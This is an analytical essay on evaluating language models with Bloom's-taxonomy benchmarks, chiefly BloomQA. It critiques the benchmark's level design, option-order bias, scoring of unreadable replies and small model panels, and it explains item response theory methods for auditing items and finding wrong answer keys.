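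Chen and colleagues also compute the Bloom spread for individual practices. They call a gap of 20 points very meaningful in one passage but set the threshold at 30 in another. By their count, the spread was large for 26 of the 36 teaching practices and for a little over a third of the practices in diet and caregiving.

If these spreads come from raw accuracies, some of them are partly noise. The test has about 11 scenarios for each dietary practice, so the accuracy for one practice at one level is based on roughly 87 answers from the eight models. Even if the rewording had no effect, the highest and lowest of four such accuracies would differ by about 11 points on average, and by more if the models tended to miss the same questions.

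### Whether models reason better than they remember

Chen and colleagues conclude that models sometimes do relatively well at higher-order reasoning but fail more often on lower-level questions. GPT-4o's results in teaching seem to support this. The model scored 71.2% at Remember, 60.8% at Understand, 48.2% at Apply and 87.9% at Analyze.

These differences are too large to be due to chance over 600 scenarios. In at least about 100 scenarios, GPT-4o must have picked the right practice at Analyze but missed it at Remember. The same comparison between Analyze and Apply gives a minimum of nearly 240. GPT-4o evidently could connect these scenarios with the right practice, so its wrong answers at Remember and Apply don't show that it lacked the knowledge.

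The Remember version is a poor test of memory. The model picks a practice from a list, which requires recognition rather than unaided recall. The taxonomy counts recognition as remembering, but the model must also work out what the person in a story did wrong, after a filter has removed the obvious hints. A thoughtful reader who had never opened Lang's *Small Teaching* could answer many of these questions, and someone who had memorized the book could miss some.

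The Analyze version gives the model more information. In SM_06, the full text of the key has six words at Remember and 33 at Analyze. Some of the additional words help a great deal. The drawback given in the key, that the practice may not work "if the timing is not well managed", is a good description of what went wrong in Dr. Lisa's class.

Analyze came third of the four levels in diet, so more text does not always help, possibly because of how the questions were reworded. Under the rewording instructions, the Remember version of a dietary question should give a specific action and its goal, while the Analyze version should explain why the practice is important. An option that states a limit of two drinks is easy to match with a man on his fourth beer, while one about the benefits and drawbacks of moderation is vaguer. In the teaching example, the Remember options are short titles and the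 Analyze options are the most informative. The easiest level in each field may therefore be the one whose options give the most information about the practice, a guess that anyone with the full set of questions could check.

Each level has its own question and its own style of option, and the two always appear together, so adding more questions of the same kind would not show which one affects the scores. An evaluator could separate their effects by combining each of the four questions with each of the four styles of option. This gives 16 versions of a scenario, so 100 scenarios would need 1,600 questions, fewer than the 2,400 that BloomQA already uses in each field. If accuracy rose whenever the options listed pros and cons, whatever the question asked, the cause would be the wording of the options. Evidence that the level itself has an effect would be much stronger if accuracy depended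 on the question regardless of the option style, though each level would also need several differently worded questions.

Showing models the options without the scenario would also help. If they still chose the correct option more often than chance, the rewording must have made it stand out.

Chen and colleagues' training experiment raises the same doubt. They trained smaller models on invented conversations that moved through the four levels in order, each between an expert and a client or teacher. They report the largest gains in teaching, especially at Apply and Analyze, and cite Qwen2.5-14B as an example. But that model gained 10.0 points at Remember, 8.3 at Understand, 6.2 at Apply and 3.8 at Analyze. Analyze had the least room to rise because it started at 84%, but the gain at Remember is still the largest when measured in logits. If the levels measured depth, conversations that practise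 reasoning should have helped most at the highest levels.

### From one level to the next

Chen and colleagues test whether the Bloom levels are cumulative, as the original taxonomy held. They measure "progression rates", the chances that a model succeeds at one level after succeeding or failing at another. They report rates of 0.87 to 1.00 after success and 0.00 to 0.34 after failure, and conclude that models resemble human learners in this respect, although the models do not move through the levels step by step.

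Results on the four versions would be strongly linked even if the levels were meaningless, because the versions share a scenario and an answer key. If a word in the story gives the answer away, a model will probably get all four right. If the story contains a mistake, such as a man who is supposed to take prenatal vitamins, the model will probably get all four wrong. An evaluator could measure this effect by writing four paraphrases of the Remember question and computing the same rates. The link between the four versions could be evidence about the levels only if it were stronger than the link between the paraphrases.

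The reported rates also can't have been calculated from single questions in teaching. The panel answered 62.0% of the Remember questions and 48.5% of the Apply questions correctly. Even if every correct Apply answer came on a scenario where the model had also answered the Remember question correctly, the rate from Remember to Apply would be 48.5/62.0, or 78%, below the reported minimum of 87%. Chen and colleagues may have pooled the three fields or counted success over a whole practice, but they do not say.

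Their comparison of directions has a further problem. After success, they found that moving from a higher level to a lower one was more likely than the reverse. After failure, moving from lower to higher was more likely. This sounds like a discovery about how models think, but for any one pair of levels it is impossible. Suppose a model answers a set of scenarios at a lower and a higher level, and let

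- *b* be the number it gets right at both levels
- *l* be the number it gets right only at the lower level
- *h* be the number it gets right only at the higher level
- *n* be the number it gets right at neither

The four rates are then as follows.

| | Lower to higher | Higher to lower |
|---|---|---|
| After success | *b* / (*b* + *l*) | *b* / (*b* + *h*) |
| After failure | *h* / (*h* + *n*) | *l* / (*l* + *n*) |

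If *h* is greater than *l*, the higher level was easier, and the left-hand rate is larger in both rows. For example, with *b* = 50, *l* = 10, *h* = 30 and *n* = 10, the rates after success are 83% and 63%, and the rates after failure are 75% and 50%. If *l* is greater than *h*, the right-hand rate is larger in both rows. Which rate is larger depends only on which level was easier, so the two rows always agree.

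The reported pattern must come from averaging over different pairs of levels, fields or models. For example, it can arise if the lower level is easier where scores are low and the higher level is easier where scores are high. Diet and caregiving roughly fit this. The directions therefore give no information beyond the accuracies.

### Other ways of testing models by level

BloomQA has no human scores, but a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues compared three OpenAI models with real students. The comparison used 8,453 questions from MoocRadar, a collection of online-course exercises with Bloom labels, and the students' average scores on the same exercises. GPT-4, the best of the models, scored 65.7%, and the students scored 74.6%.

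Questions in the middle of the taxonomy were hardest for both the models and the students. Zhang and colleagues suggest that application questions, such as mathematical problems, make slips more likely. In BloomQA, Apply was also the hardest level for models on teaching questions, but not on diet or caregiving questions. However, each level of MoocRadar contains different questions on different subjects, so the material in the middle levels may just be harder. BloomQA avoids this problem by reusing its scenarios across levels.

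Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each model's strengths resembled the students'. They sorted the questions into 20 groups, by five Bloom levels and four kinds of knowledge, and correlated each model's accuracies across the groups with the students'. The correlation rose from 0.262 for the oldest model to 0.474 for GPT-4. Even 0.474 accounts for only about 22% of the variation. Some groups contained a single question, so their accuracy could only be 0% or 100%, yet they counted as much as groups with many questions.

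A later project applies the levels to the steps of a solution. Duan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BloomEval*, labelled 94,602 mathematics problems and the steps that solve them. They assume that good reasoning climbs the levels in order, and they look for three departures from this:

- a hierarchy break, in which the solution never reaches the level that the problem requires
- a hierarchy jump, in which it skips a level on the way up
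- overthinking, in which it uses methods above the required level

The study tested 14 models on 1,000 problems. Hierarchy breaks appeared in 7% to 16% of correct answers and in 25% to 44% of wrong ones, depending on the model. This is unsurprising, because a solution that stops halfway lacks its final steps and is usually wrong. Overthinking was also more common in wrong answers.

Duan and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 models skipped Bloom levels in a larger share of their correct answers than of their wrong ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, skipped a level in 24.5% of its correct answers and 9.5% of its wrong ones. These figures cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that models often reach correct answers by flawed reasoning, because if skipping levels were a fault, it should go with more errors. Capable solvers may just leave out steps they find obvious, as mathematicians do when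 they write proofs.

The labels are less reliable than the size of the collection suggests. Three older language models did most of the labelling, and they agreed well with experts, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But when Duan and colleagues asked the 14 tested models to name the level of a problem, the best got 47.6% right, or 58.0% when given the solution steps. The labelling models had received detailed instructions and examples, so the good agreement may depend on everyone following the same rules, and another team's rules could produce different labels.

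### Which levels benchmarks cover

Two surveys from 2025 differ on which Bloom levels existing benchmarks test. In *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) classified 43 tasks that companies commonly use to present new models. They assigned one to Remember, 11 to Understand, 15 to Apply, 16 to Analyze, and none to Evaluate or Create. In *From Remembering to Metacognition*, Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the questions in 23 benchmarks, and report that most of the benchmarks concentrate on remembering and understanding.

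The two surveys' results differ partly because they chose different benchmarks and partly because one labelled whole tasks and the other labelled single questions. Huber and Niklaus warn that one subject in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, can mix simple recall with complex reasoning. Later citations obscure the disagreement, because both Chen and colleagues and the second survey cite Huber and Niklaus as showing that benchmarks concentrate on the lower levels, although the largest group Huber and Niklaus found was Analyze.

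The second survey's check on its labels is too loose to establish that remembering and understanding dominate. The survey reports at least 90% agreement between its labels and those of human experts, but it counts two labels as agreeing even if they are one level apart. By that rule, two people who labelled questions at random on a six-level scale would agree 44% of the time. A program that always answered "Understand" would be marked right on every Remember, Understand and Apply question.

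In one of the survey's examples, the label describes the topic of the question, not the task. The question describes a teacher who designs a new curriculum and asks which role this demonstrates. The survey labels it Creating because the teacher creates something, but the examinee only has to choose the name of a role.

Huber and Niklaus also found that models generally did better at the lower levels, the opposite of BloomQA's result in teaching. GPT-4 scored 99% at Remember and 76% at Analyze. But the only Remember task is counting the objects in a list, which hardly tests memory, and the small Claude 3 model in the study scored lower on it (46%) than at any other level. Neither their result nor BloomQA's is good evidence of how well models remember.

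In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), simple classifiers could identify a prompt's Bloom level from a model's internal activity, and they mostly confused neighbouring levels. This shows that prompts at different levels affect the model differently, but not that the model thinks in different ways, because the classifiers may have picked up the vocabulary. Create prompts tend to contain words like "design", and Remember prompts words like "list". It is doubtful whether such verbs identify a level even in human exams, and *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* (Larsen, Endo and Yee, 2022) treats the link between verbs and levels as an assumption that needs testing.

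### Levels in exams for people

Evidence from human exams is mixed on whether questions at higher Bloom levels are harder and whether people can agree on a question's level. The odd results for models are therefore less interesting than they would be if the levels worked well for human students.

The study of the Iranian entrance exam found a fairly strong link between Bloom level and difficulty. In the exam, 1,000 applicants for doctoral study in English answered 30 multiple-choice questions. Experts had assigned eight of the questions to Remember, 15 to Understand and seven to Analyze. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that 56% of the applicants had mastered Remember, 39% Understand and 28% Analyze. The level accounted for 45% of the variation in difficulty. However, the regression gave Understand and Analyze the same coefficient, so the link came from Remember questions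 being easier than the rest. The researchers had also used the applicants' answers to revise the experts' labels, which may have strengthened the link.

Other exams show a weaker pattern or none. *Development and Test-Item Analysis of a Freely Available 1900-Item Question Bank* covers questions for trainee rheumatologists. Average scores were 67.7% for recalling facts (the lowest level), 71.5% for understanding them (the next level) and 40.5% for Evaluation. Recall was therefore slightly harder than understanding, and questions within each level varied widely.

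Japan's national exams for IT engineers come in four grades of increasing difficulty. *Automated Classification of Bloom's Taxonomy Levels for Japan's Information Technology Engineers Examinations* (Seto, Flanagan and colleagues) classified 290 of the questions and found nearly the same mix of Bloom levels at every grade. Remember questions made up 32% of the easiest exam and 26% of the hardest, while Analyze questions made up 2% and 6%. The paper suggests that the higher grades are harder because they require more specialised knowledge. This is plausible, since remembering an obscure fact about database security can be harder than analysing a simple table.

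Questions at higher Bloom levels may also separate strong students from weak ones better than questions at lower levels do. They did in a test used by ten Brazilian medical schools, according to *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties*. The expert judges in that study predicted a question's difficulty correctly only 54% of the time, so a question writer's guess about difficulty is not a reliable substitute for data.

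People also disagree about the levels themselves. The Iranian study had six experts label the questions and kept their labels separate, because combining them would have put nearly every question in all three levels. In the Japanese study, automatic classifiers made most of their errors by confusing Remember and Understand. The best of them matched the human label 71% of the time with four levels, but a classifier that only had to separate the lower two from the upper two reached 88%. Huber and Niklaus's labels agreed with those of language models at a kappa of about 0.63, with partial credit for near misses. They also trained a classifier on 21,380 learning objectives. It worked very well on other learning objectives, but its labels for the benchmark tasks hardly agreed with any of the others, with a kappa of 0.04 at most. A description of what a course should teach is apparently quite different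 from a question that a student has to answer.

Even careful raters would still disagree to some extent, because a question's level depends partly on who is answering. *Examining Bloom's Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions* found that students who got a question wrong were more likely to call it higher-order than students who got it right. Someone who has seen a similar case can answer from memory, while a beginner has to reason it out. Evaluators seldom know what a language model's training data contained. A question that requires analysis from a dietetics student may require only recall from a model trained on thousands of dietary articles.

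### The dispute over the hierarchy

Critics of the taxonomy mostly object to the idea that each level builds on the ones below. *Understanding Bloom's Revised Taxonomy in Biology Education*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, reports that studies of the original version found no strong support for this idea, and that this led to the 2001 revision. *EduEval* (2025), a Chinese school benchmark, also faults the taxonomy for assuming a rigid progression and for ignoring mental processes that occur together. It uses six levels of its own instead, but still describes the higher ones as building on the lower.

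The Iranian data can be used to check whether the three levels are strictly cumulative. If they were, an applicant could only have mastered none of them, Remember alone, Remember and Understand, or all three. The statistical model placed about 80% of the applicants in one of these groups, and the paper treats the rarity of most other combinations as support for a hierarchy. But 13.7% had mastered Understand and Analyze without Remember, almost twice the 7.2% who had mastered Remember and Understand without Analyze. This may be because the exam covered grammar, vocabulary and reading, so a person could follow an argument in English without knowing a rare word that appeared in another question. The hierarchy gives a clear prediction only when questions at different levels cover the same material, as BloomQA's do.

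Some results do support a hierarchy of levels. Duan and colleagues cite a 1973 analysis by Madaus, Woods and Nuttall as showing that students need the lower levels before the higher ones. *Low-Stakes, Growth-Oriented Testing in Large-Enrollment General Chemistry 1* found that difficulty followed a hierarchy in a large chemistry course, but the course used Marzano's taxonomy rather than Bloom's. Marzano's levels run from retrieval through comprehension and analysis to the use of knowledge.

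Defenders of the taxonomy also have a good reply to the exams in which higher-level questions were no harder. The taxonomy orders questions by the complexity of the thinking they require, and complexity is only one source of difficulty. The newsletter Faculty Focus (2013) made this point when it warned university teachers not to assume that a difficult question leads to higher-order thinking. The overlap between levels in the 2001 revision also allows for some exceptions. And many teachers use the taxonomy to plan exams that test more than facts, which it can help them do even if the order of the levels is rough.

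This reply successfully defends the taxonomy, but it weakens the case for using the Bloom spread to measure depth. If a level can be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to complexity, a gap in accuracy between two levels does not measure how deeply a model understands. A defender could argue that the Analyze versions of BloomQA's questions don't require analysis. That may well be true, but then GPT-4o's 87.9% isn't evidence of good analysis.

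To help decide what the four versions measure, an evaluator could give them to first-year dietetics students and experienced dietitians. If the dietitians' lead were much larger at Analyze than at Remember, the Analyze questions would probably depend on something that comes with expertise. If the students, like the models, found Analyze the easiest level in teaching and caregiving, the wording would more likely be the cause.

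## Running the test and scoring each question

The wording of the options and the conditions of the test can both change a model's score even when the model's knowledge stays the same. Chen and colleagues sent each model a scenario, a question and the lettered options, told it to reply with the letter alone, and capped the reply at 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, to 0, so that the model always chose the most probable token.

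### A letter or a chain of reasoning

Letter-only replies are easy to mark because a program can compare each one with the answer key without interpreting what the model meant. BloomQA's main panel produced 57,600 such replies.

The drawback is that the model can't work through a case before it answers, so the score measures its immediate choice. That is a fair test of a tool that has to sort thousands of cases quickly, but a chatbot answering a family's question about stroke care would normally be able to work through the problem first. Many newer models write long reasoning before they answer, and a 32-token limit could cut them off before they give a letter.

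The restriction is especially odd at the Analyze level, where the model has to compare the pros and cons of four or five practices without writing out the comparison. An evaluator with the resources should run the test both with and without written reasoning. If reasoning raised scores much more at Analyze than at Remember, that would be some evidence that the two levels require different kinds of thinking.

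### The order of the options

In 2023, the position of the correct option affected language models much more than it usually affects a person who knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues moved the correct option in single-choice questions from online courses that year. GPT-4 scored 63.5% with the options in their normal order, 72.7% with the correct option first and 52.0% with it last. The gap of almost 21 points between first and last was larger than GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT on the same questions.

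ChatGPT scored 48.9% normally, 44.0% when the correct answer was listed first and 41.2% when it was listed last. Zhang and colleagues called ChatGPT the more robust model because its scores varied less than the other model's. But its accuracy fell in both positions, so it presumably did better when the correct answer was in the middle.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives the example of a small model, Phi-3-mini, that was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. The researchers rotated the options so that heat was at A, B, C and D in turn. The model answered A every time, so it was right once and wrong three times. But its preference for A was fairly weak. When heat was at B or C, the model gave 44% of the probability to heat and 56% to the option at A.

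More recent models are less sensitive to answer order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question at each of the four letters in turn. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions.

| Model | Direct answer | With "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
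| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning reduced the gap for most models, and Li and colleagues found almost no gap in models with a built-in reasoning mode. But GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese versions of the questions, even with step-by-step reasoning, and 8.1 points in English when the prompt included five worked examples. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 8.1 points when it answered directly, as BloomQA requires.

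A stable total can hide changes on single questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test and found no systematic change in the accuracy of any of its eight main models. Some small models had equally steady totals, but only because gains and losses cancelled out across the 25–30% of questions where their results changed. The frontier models' results changed on between 0.5% and 6.2% of questions. These changes matter when scoring each question, but not when only ranking models.

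Order effects are also easier to detect at some levels of accuracy. *Bits or permutations* (2026) cites a study in which Tamba tested four models and found detectable effects only when accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Six of BloomQA's eight models averaged between 67% and 73% in teaching, which is within that range.

BloomQA's instructions for rewording the options required the language model to keep their letters, so the correct answer has the same letter in all four Bloom versions of a question. A model that favours that letter is likely to score higher on all four, which makes its results at different levels look more closely linked than they are.

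The best way to correct for a model's preference for certain answer letters is to ask each question several times, with the correct answer in every position equally often, and average the results. This takes four or five times as many queries. Spreading the correct answers evenly over the letters across the test takes no extra queries and stops a favourite letter from raising the model's total score, but it doesn't remove the bias from each question.

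### Repeated runs and secret tests

Temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer every time. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) note in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that models can give different outputs to identical prompts even when they always take the most probable word. Temperature 0 can also hide uncertainty. If a model gives one option a 51% probability and another 49%, it will nearly always choose the first and appear certain.

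Running a test several times at a higher temperature shows how consistently the model gives each answer. Chance variation in those answers affects scores on single questions much more than totals. For a total over 2,400 questions, it produces a standard error of at most about one percentage point. But if a model picks the key 70% of the time on one question, its score over ten runs will typically be off by about 14 points. Repeated runs do not add examinees, so ten runs of GPT-4o measure GPT-4o more precisely but don't show whether stronger models do better on the question.

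The test should also be new to the models that take it. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that runs models on datasets their developers can't see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. Participation is voluntary, and the first tests cover quantum science, genomics and video for public safety.

If the questions are secret, outsiders can't find faults in them. Readers can discover the giveaway word in item SM_06 only because Chen and colleagues printed the question. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and the full table of results, and keep the other questions private. Leaks matter less for generated tests because the program can write new scenarios to replace the leaked ones.

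BloomQA's training experiment illustrates the risk of test material leaking into training data. Chen and colleagues used the same pool of scenarios for the training conversations and the 600-scenario test. Unless they excluded those 600 from training, the trained models were tested on stories already covered in their training data. The conversations did not contain the multiple-choice options, but part of the reported gain could still come from earlier exposure to the stories.

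### When a reply contains no answer

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models in that experiment, correctly answered only 4.5% of the diet questions at the Understand level, when guessing would give 25%. That is 27 right out of 600, compared with about 150, give or take 11, from guessing. Ignorance alone can't explain such a low score, and neither can always replying with the same letter, provided that the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters.

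The most likely explanation is that most replies contained no letter the marking program could read. The model may have started an explanation and run out of tokens, or repeated the text of an option, and the program would have counted either as wrong. If the model was guessing whenever it gave a letter, about 18% of its replies were readable, since a quarter of 18% is 4.5%.

The same model scored 31.7% on diet at Remember, 18.3% at Apply and 9.2% at Analyze. The scores may differ simply because the rewording produced longer options at some levels, which led the model to discuss them. They therefore don't establish that the model can remember dietary advice but not understand it.

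In the main panel, Mixtral 8×7B did no better than guessing in teaching, yet it averaged 68.2% in caregiving, which also has five options per question. A model is unlikely to know so much about caring for stroke patients and nothing about teaching, especially if some teaching questions can be solved by matching words. Mixtral may have answered every teaching question with the same letter, which would explain the low score. Anyone with the raw replies could check by counting the letters.

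An evaluator should report the share of unreadable replies separately from the share of wrong answers. It also helps to read twenty or thirty raw replies from each model before running the full test. If a model writes "The correct option is B", the marking program should accept it, because the test is meant to measure knowledge of diet, not obedience to a format.

### Difficulty and discrimination by hand

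After marking, the evaluator enters the results in the response matrix. The table below shows the models' results on two invented items alongside their real teaching averages, which serve as their total scores. A 1 means the model chose the correct option.

| Model | Teaching average | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.2% | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.2% | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.7% | 1 | 1 |
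| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-80B | 68.2% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.3% | 0 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 20.6% | 0 | 1 |

Six of the eight models got each item right, so both items have a difficulty of 75%. Discrimination, the correlation with the total score, separates them. For right-or-wrong items it comes to

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *M*₁ is the average total of the models that got the item right, *M*₀ is the average total of those that got it wrong, *s* is the standard deviation of all the totals, and *p* is the proportion of models that got the item right. Strictly, the total should exclude the item itself, because otherwise the item is partly correlated with itself. With 2,400 items, including it changes a total by at most 0.04 percentage points, so this hardly matters.

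For item 1, the successful models average 70.75% and the others 28.45%. The standard deviation is 18.84 points, which gives

*r* = (70.75 − 28.45) / 18.84 × 0.433 ≈ 0.97

On item 1, success goes with a high total score, as it should. On item 2, the models that answered correctly average 55.83% and the two that failed average 73.20%, so *r* is about −0.40. The two best models failed this item while Mixtral answered it correctly, which suggests that the answer key is wrong or a second answer is defensible.

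With only eight models, one answer can change these figures a lot. Mixtral has a one-in-five chance of guessing a five-option item correctly, and if it guessed item 1 correctly, the item's discrimination would fall from 0.97 to 0.48. A good item that only DeepSeek-V3 missed would have a discrimination of −0.26, far below the 0.10 that the University of Washington guide treats as poor. Two of eight models can miss an item in only 28 ways, so if chance alone decided which two missed it, one such item in 28 would look exactly like item 2.

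Llama and Mixtral account for three-quarters of the variance in these totals. Discrimination in the teaching set therefore mostly reflects whether an item separates these two models from the other six, whose averages are all within about six points of each other. If Mixtral's low score comes from a fault in its replies, as seems possible, many teaching items look more discriminating than they are.

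### Item curves

Item response theory (IRT) replaces these two statistics with a curve for each item. Ability runs along the bottom of the graph and the chance of choosing the key runs up the side, so the curve normally rises from left to right in an S shape. In the Rasch model all the curves have the same shape, and only their position differs. Larger IRT models let the shape vary too:

- two-parameter model: *P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))
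- three-parameter model: *P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*))
- four-parameter model: *P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

*P* is the probability that a model with ability θ chooses the key, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts a logit to a probability.

Difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which the curve is halfway up. Raising it moves the curve to the right, so a model needs more ability for the same chance of success. Discrimination, *a*, sets how steep the curve is at that point. On a steep curve, a small difference in ability changes a probable failure to a probable success. An item with *a* near zero has an almost flat curve, so it can't be used to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

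The floor, *c*, is the chance that a very weak model picks the key. It is about 0.25 with four options, or less if one distractor attracts weak models. The ceiling, *d*, is the chance that a very strong model picks the key. It is slightly below 1 if strong examinees sometimes make careless mistakes, and far below 1 if the item is flawed.

The next table gives the chance of success for an item with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. The floor is 0.25 in the second and third rows, and the ceiling is 0.90 in the third.

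| Model | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parameters | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Three parameters | 26% | 34% | 63% | 91% | 99% |
| Four parameters | 26% | 33% | 58% | 82% | 89% |

The two-parameter model is unrealistic for weak examinees on a multiple-choice test because it gives them almost no chance of guessing correctly. But each added parameter requires more data to estimate.

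Unlike percentages, IRT can place two models on the same ability scale when one gets 80% on easy items and the other gets 60% on hard items, as long as the two sets share some items or some models took both. Evaluators can also use the curves to choose the most informative items for each model.

### Why eight models are too few

Chen and colleagues judged a full IRT analysis infeasible. They write that it typically needs more than 300 models with independent answers, and they had only a few models with correlated outputs.

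For example, all the models from GPT-4o upward got item 1 right, and Llama and Mixtral got it wrong. A curve that jumps from 0 to 1 anywhere between Llama's ability and GPT-4o's fits these answers perfectly. The estimate of discrimination therefore grows without limit, and the difficulty could lie anywhere in that gap, which corresponds to 31 percentage points in the totals. A four-parameter curve would be even worse, because it requires estimating four numbers from eight right-or-wrong answers.

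Correlated answers worsen the shortage. If GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tend to make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data, the second model's answers add less information than a new examinee's would, and the effective size of the panel is smaller than eight.

In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu (2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*) found that errors in item estimates shrink with the square root of the number of models, so quadrupling the number of models halves the error. If this rule held for panels as small as BloomQA's, going from eight models to 300 would reduce the error by a factor of about six.

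Their own method gets more out of each model by using the probability it gives to the key in place of a plain right or wrong. In the radiator example, Phi-3-mini's answer with heat at B would count as 0.44 instead of 0. The method finds the curves that make the following sum, taken over all models and items, as small as possible:

−[*q* log *P* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *P*)]

Here *q* is the recorded answer and *P* is the chance that the curve predicts. The formula works for any *q* from 0 to 1, so it can put models on one scale whether or not their probabilities are available.

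In the simulations, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that had only right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 with right-or-wrong answers. This gain depends on the probabilities being less noisy than single answers, an assumption the researchers built into the simulation. Conversely, adding right-or-wrong answers to a panel with probabilities made the item estimates worse until there were many such answers.

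Two public leaderboards had tested 22 of the same models on MMLU, but one recorded probabilities and the other recorded right-or-wrong answers. The right-or-wrong records tended to give higher ability estimates. For example, if a model gives the correct answer 60% of the probability, the first leaderboard counts this as 0.6 and the second as a full success. Converting the probabilities into choices removed much of the discrepancy, but not all of it, so combining results from different leaderboards is risky even when the questions are the same. Some companies also don't disclose probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability to record.

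*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the length of a model's written reasoning to help estimate its ability, much as examiners use the time a pupil takes over a question. Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open models on four sets of mathematics problems and found that more capable models wrote more. Including length gave more precise estimates of ability than plain IRT, and fewer models were needed to estimate the items. The method can't be used when models answer only with a letter, because there is no written reasoning to measure. It could also mislead on very hard problems because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, some models write at length on them and still get the answer wrong.

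Qu and colleagues address a different obstacle, the size of the calculation. With 2,211 models, a standard IRT program failed to reach a solution on four of six large benchmarks. Their method reached a solution on all six and was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. This helps people with a large panel of models, but it can't make up for the information missing from a small one.

Even with these methods, eight models are too few to fit 2,400 separate curves. BloomQA could have used a larger panel, since letter-only answers are short and take little compute, and dozens of open models of different sizes and families could take the test. Testing fifty models would require 120,000 short replies per field. Chen and colleagues instead pooled the items that belong to the same practice, which is sensible for scoring practices but gives up on finding faults in single items.

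### Finding wrong keys

A large panel of models can show which answer keys are probably wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) analysed the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three test science and mathematics. In the other four, each item offers two or four responses to a user's request, and the key is the response the benchmark's makers consider best. The models date from 2023 to 2026 and range from very small open models to the best commercial ones. To limit duplication, Land and Bikel left out models whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with those of another model in the panel.

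They first removed 137 items where the most common answer was invalid or tied, and 1,685 where every ordinary language model gave the same answer. This left 19,164 items. They then estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 items whose correlation with the rest of the test was above 0.2, so that the worst items would not distort the scale.

With the abilities fixed, they fitted two curves to each item. One has its ceiling forced to 1, so the chance of choosing the key rises with ability. The other has its ceiling forced to 0, so the chance falls as ability rises. Their indicator compares how well the two curves fit:

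Δℓ = ℓ(*d* = 0) − ℓ(*d* = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed answers are under the curve. A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve fits better. Stronger models choose the keyed answer less often, as they would if the key were wrong. Item 2 in the invented example has this pattern.

Land and Bikel found that the simpler approach of estimating the ceiling freely and looking for low values catches many wrong keys but ranks the items less well, because almost two-thirds of the estimates were practically 1 and the calculation sometimes settled on a poor solution. One item with a wrong key received a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, but comparing forced ceilings flagged it clearly.

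The table shows how many of the most suspicious items really had a wrong key, for the new indicator and four simpler ones.

| Ranking by | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced ceilings | 98% | 95% |
| Low ceiling, estimated freely | 95% | 87% |
| Errors by the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with the rest of the test | 98% | 88% |
| Low discrimination in a two-parameter model | 95% | 72.5% |

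The new method is the best overall, but the classical correlation does equally well on the first 100 items. For someone who only has time to read 100 items, the correlation would be good enough, and an ordinary spreadsheet can calculate it.

These percentages leave out items with no single best answer. Among all 874 items with a positive Δℓ, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items that were not flagged. GPT-5.4, a language model, gave the verdicts after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. It could share the panel's mistakes, so the 95% partly measures agreement among strong models. Land and Bikel also read every item with a Δℓ above 0.05 themselves, except those in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes defended a key when both responses were acceptable.

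The errors had three main sources. The most common was a mechanical rule for choosing the answer key. One benchmark pairs a short response that is supposed to be right with a longer one that contains a planted error, but some of the short responses are useless. When a user asked for a program to find the common elements of two arrays, the keyed response restated the task in one sentence, while the rejected response contained a working program.

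Other errors came from older benchmarks. In one problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The answer marked correct is 150, but the right answer is 240, which isn't among the options.

Some items had no single option that could be defended as the only correct answer. In one mathematics item, two options differed only by a space in the code for the formula. Another item asked for the price of a carriage ride in which each hour after the first paid hour is "twice the cost". This could mean twice the price of the first paid hour or twice the price of the previous hour, and the options included both results.

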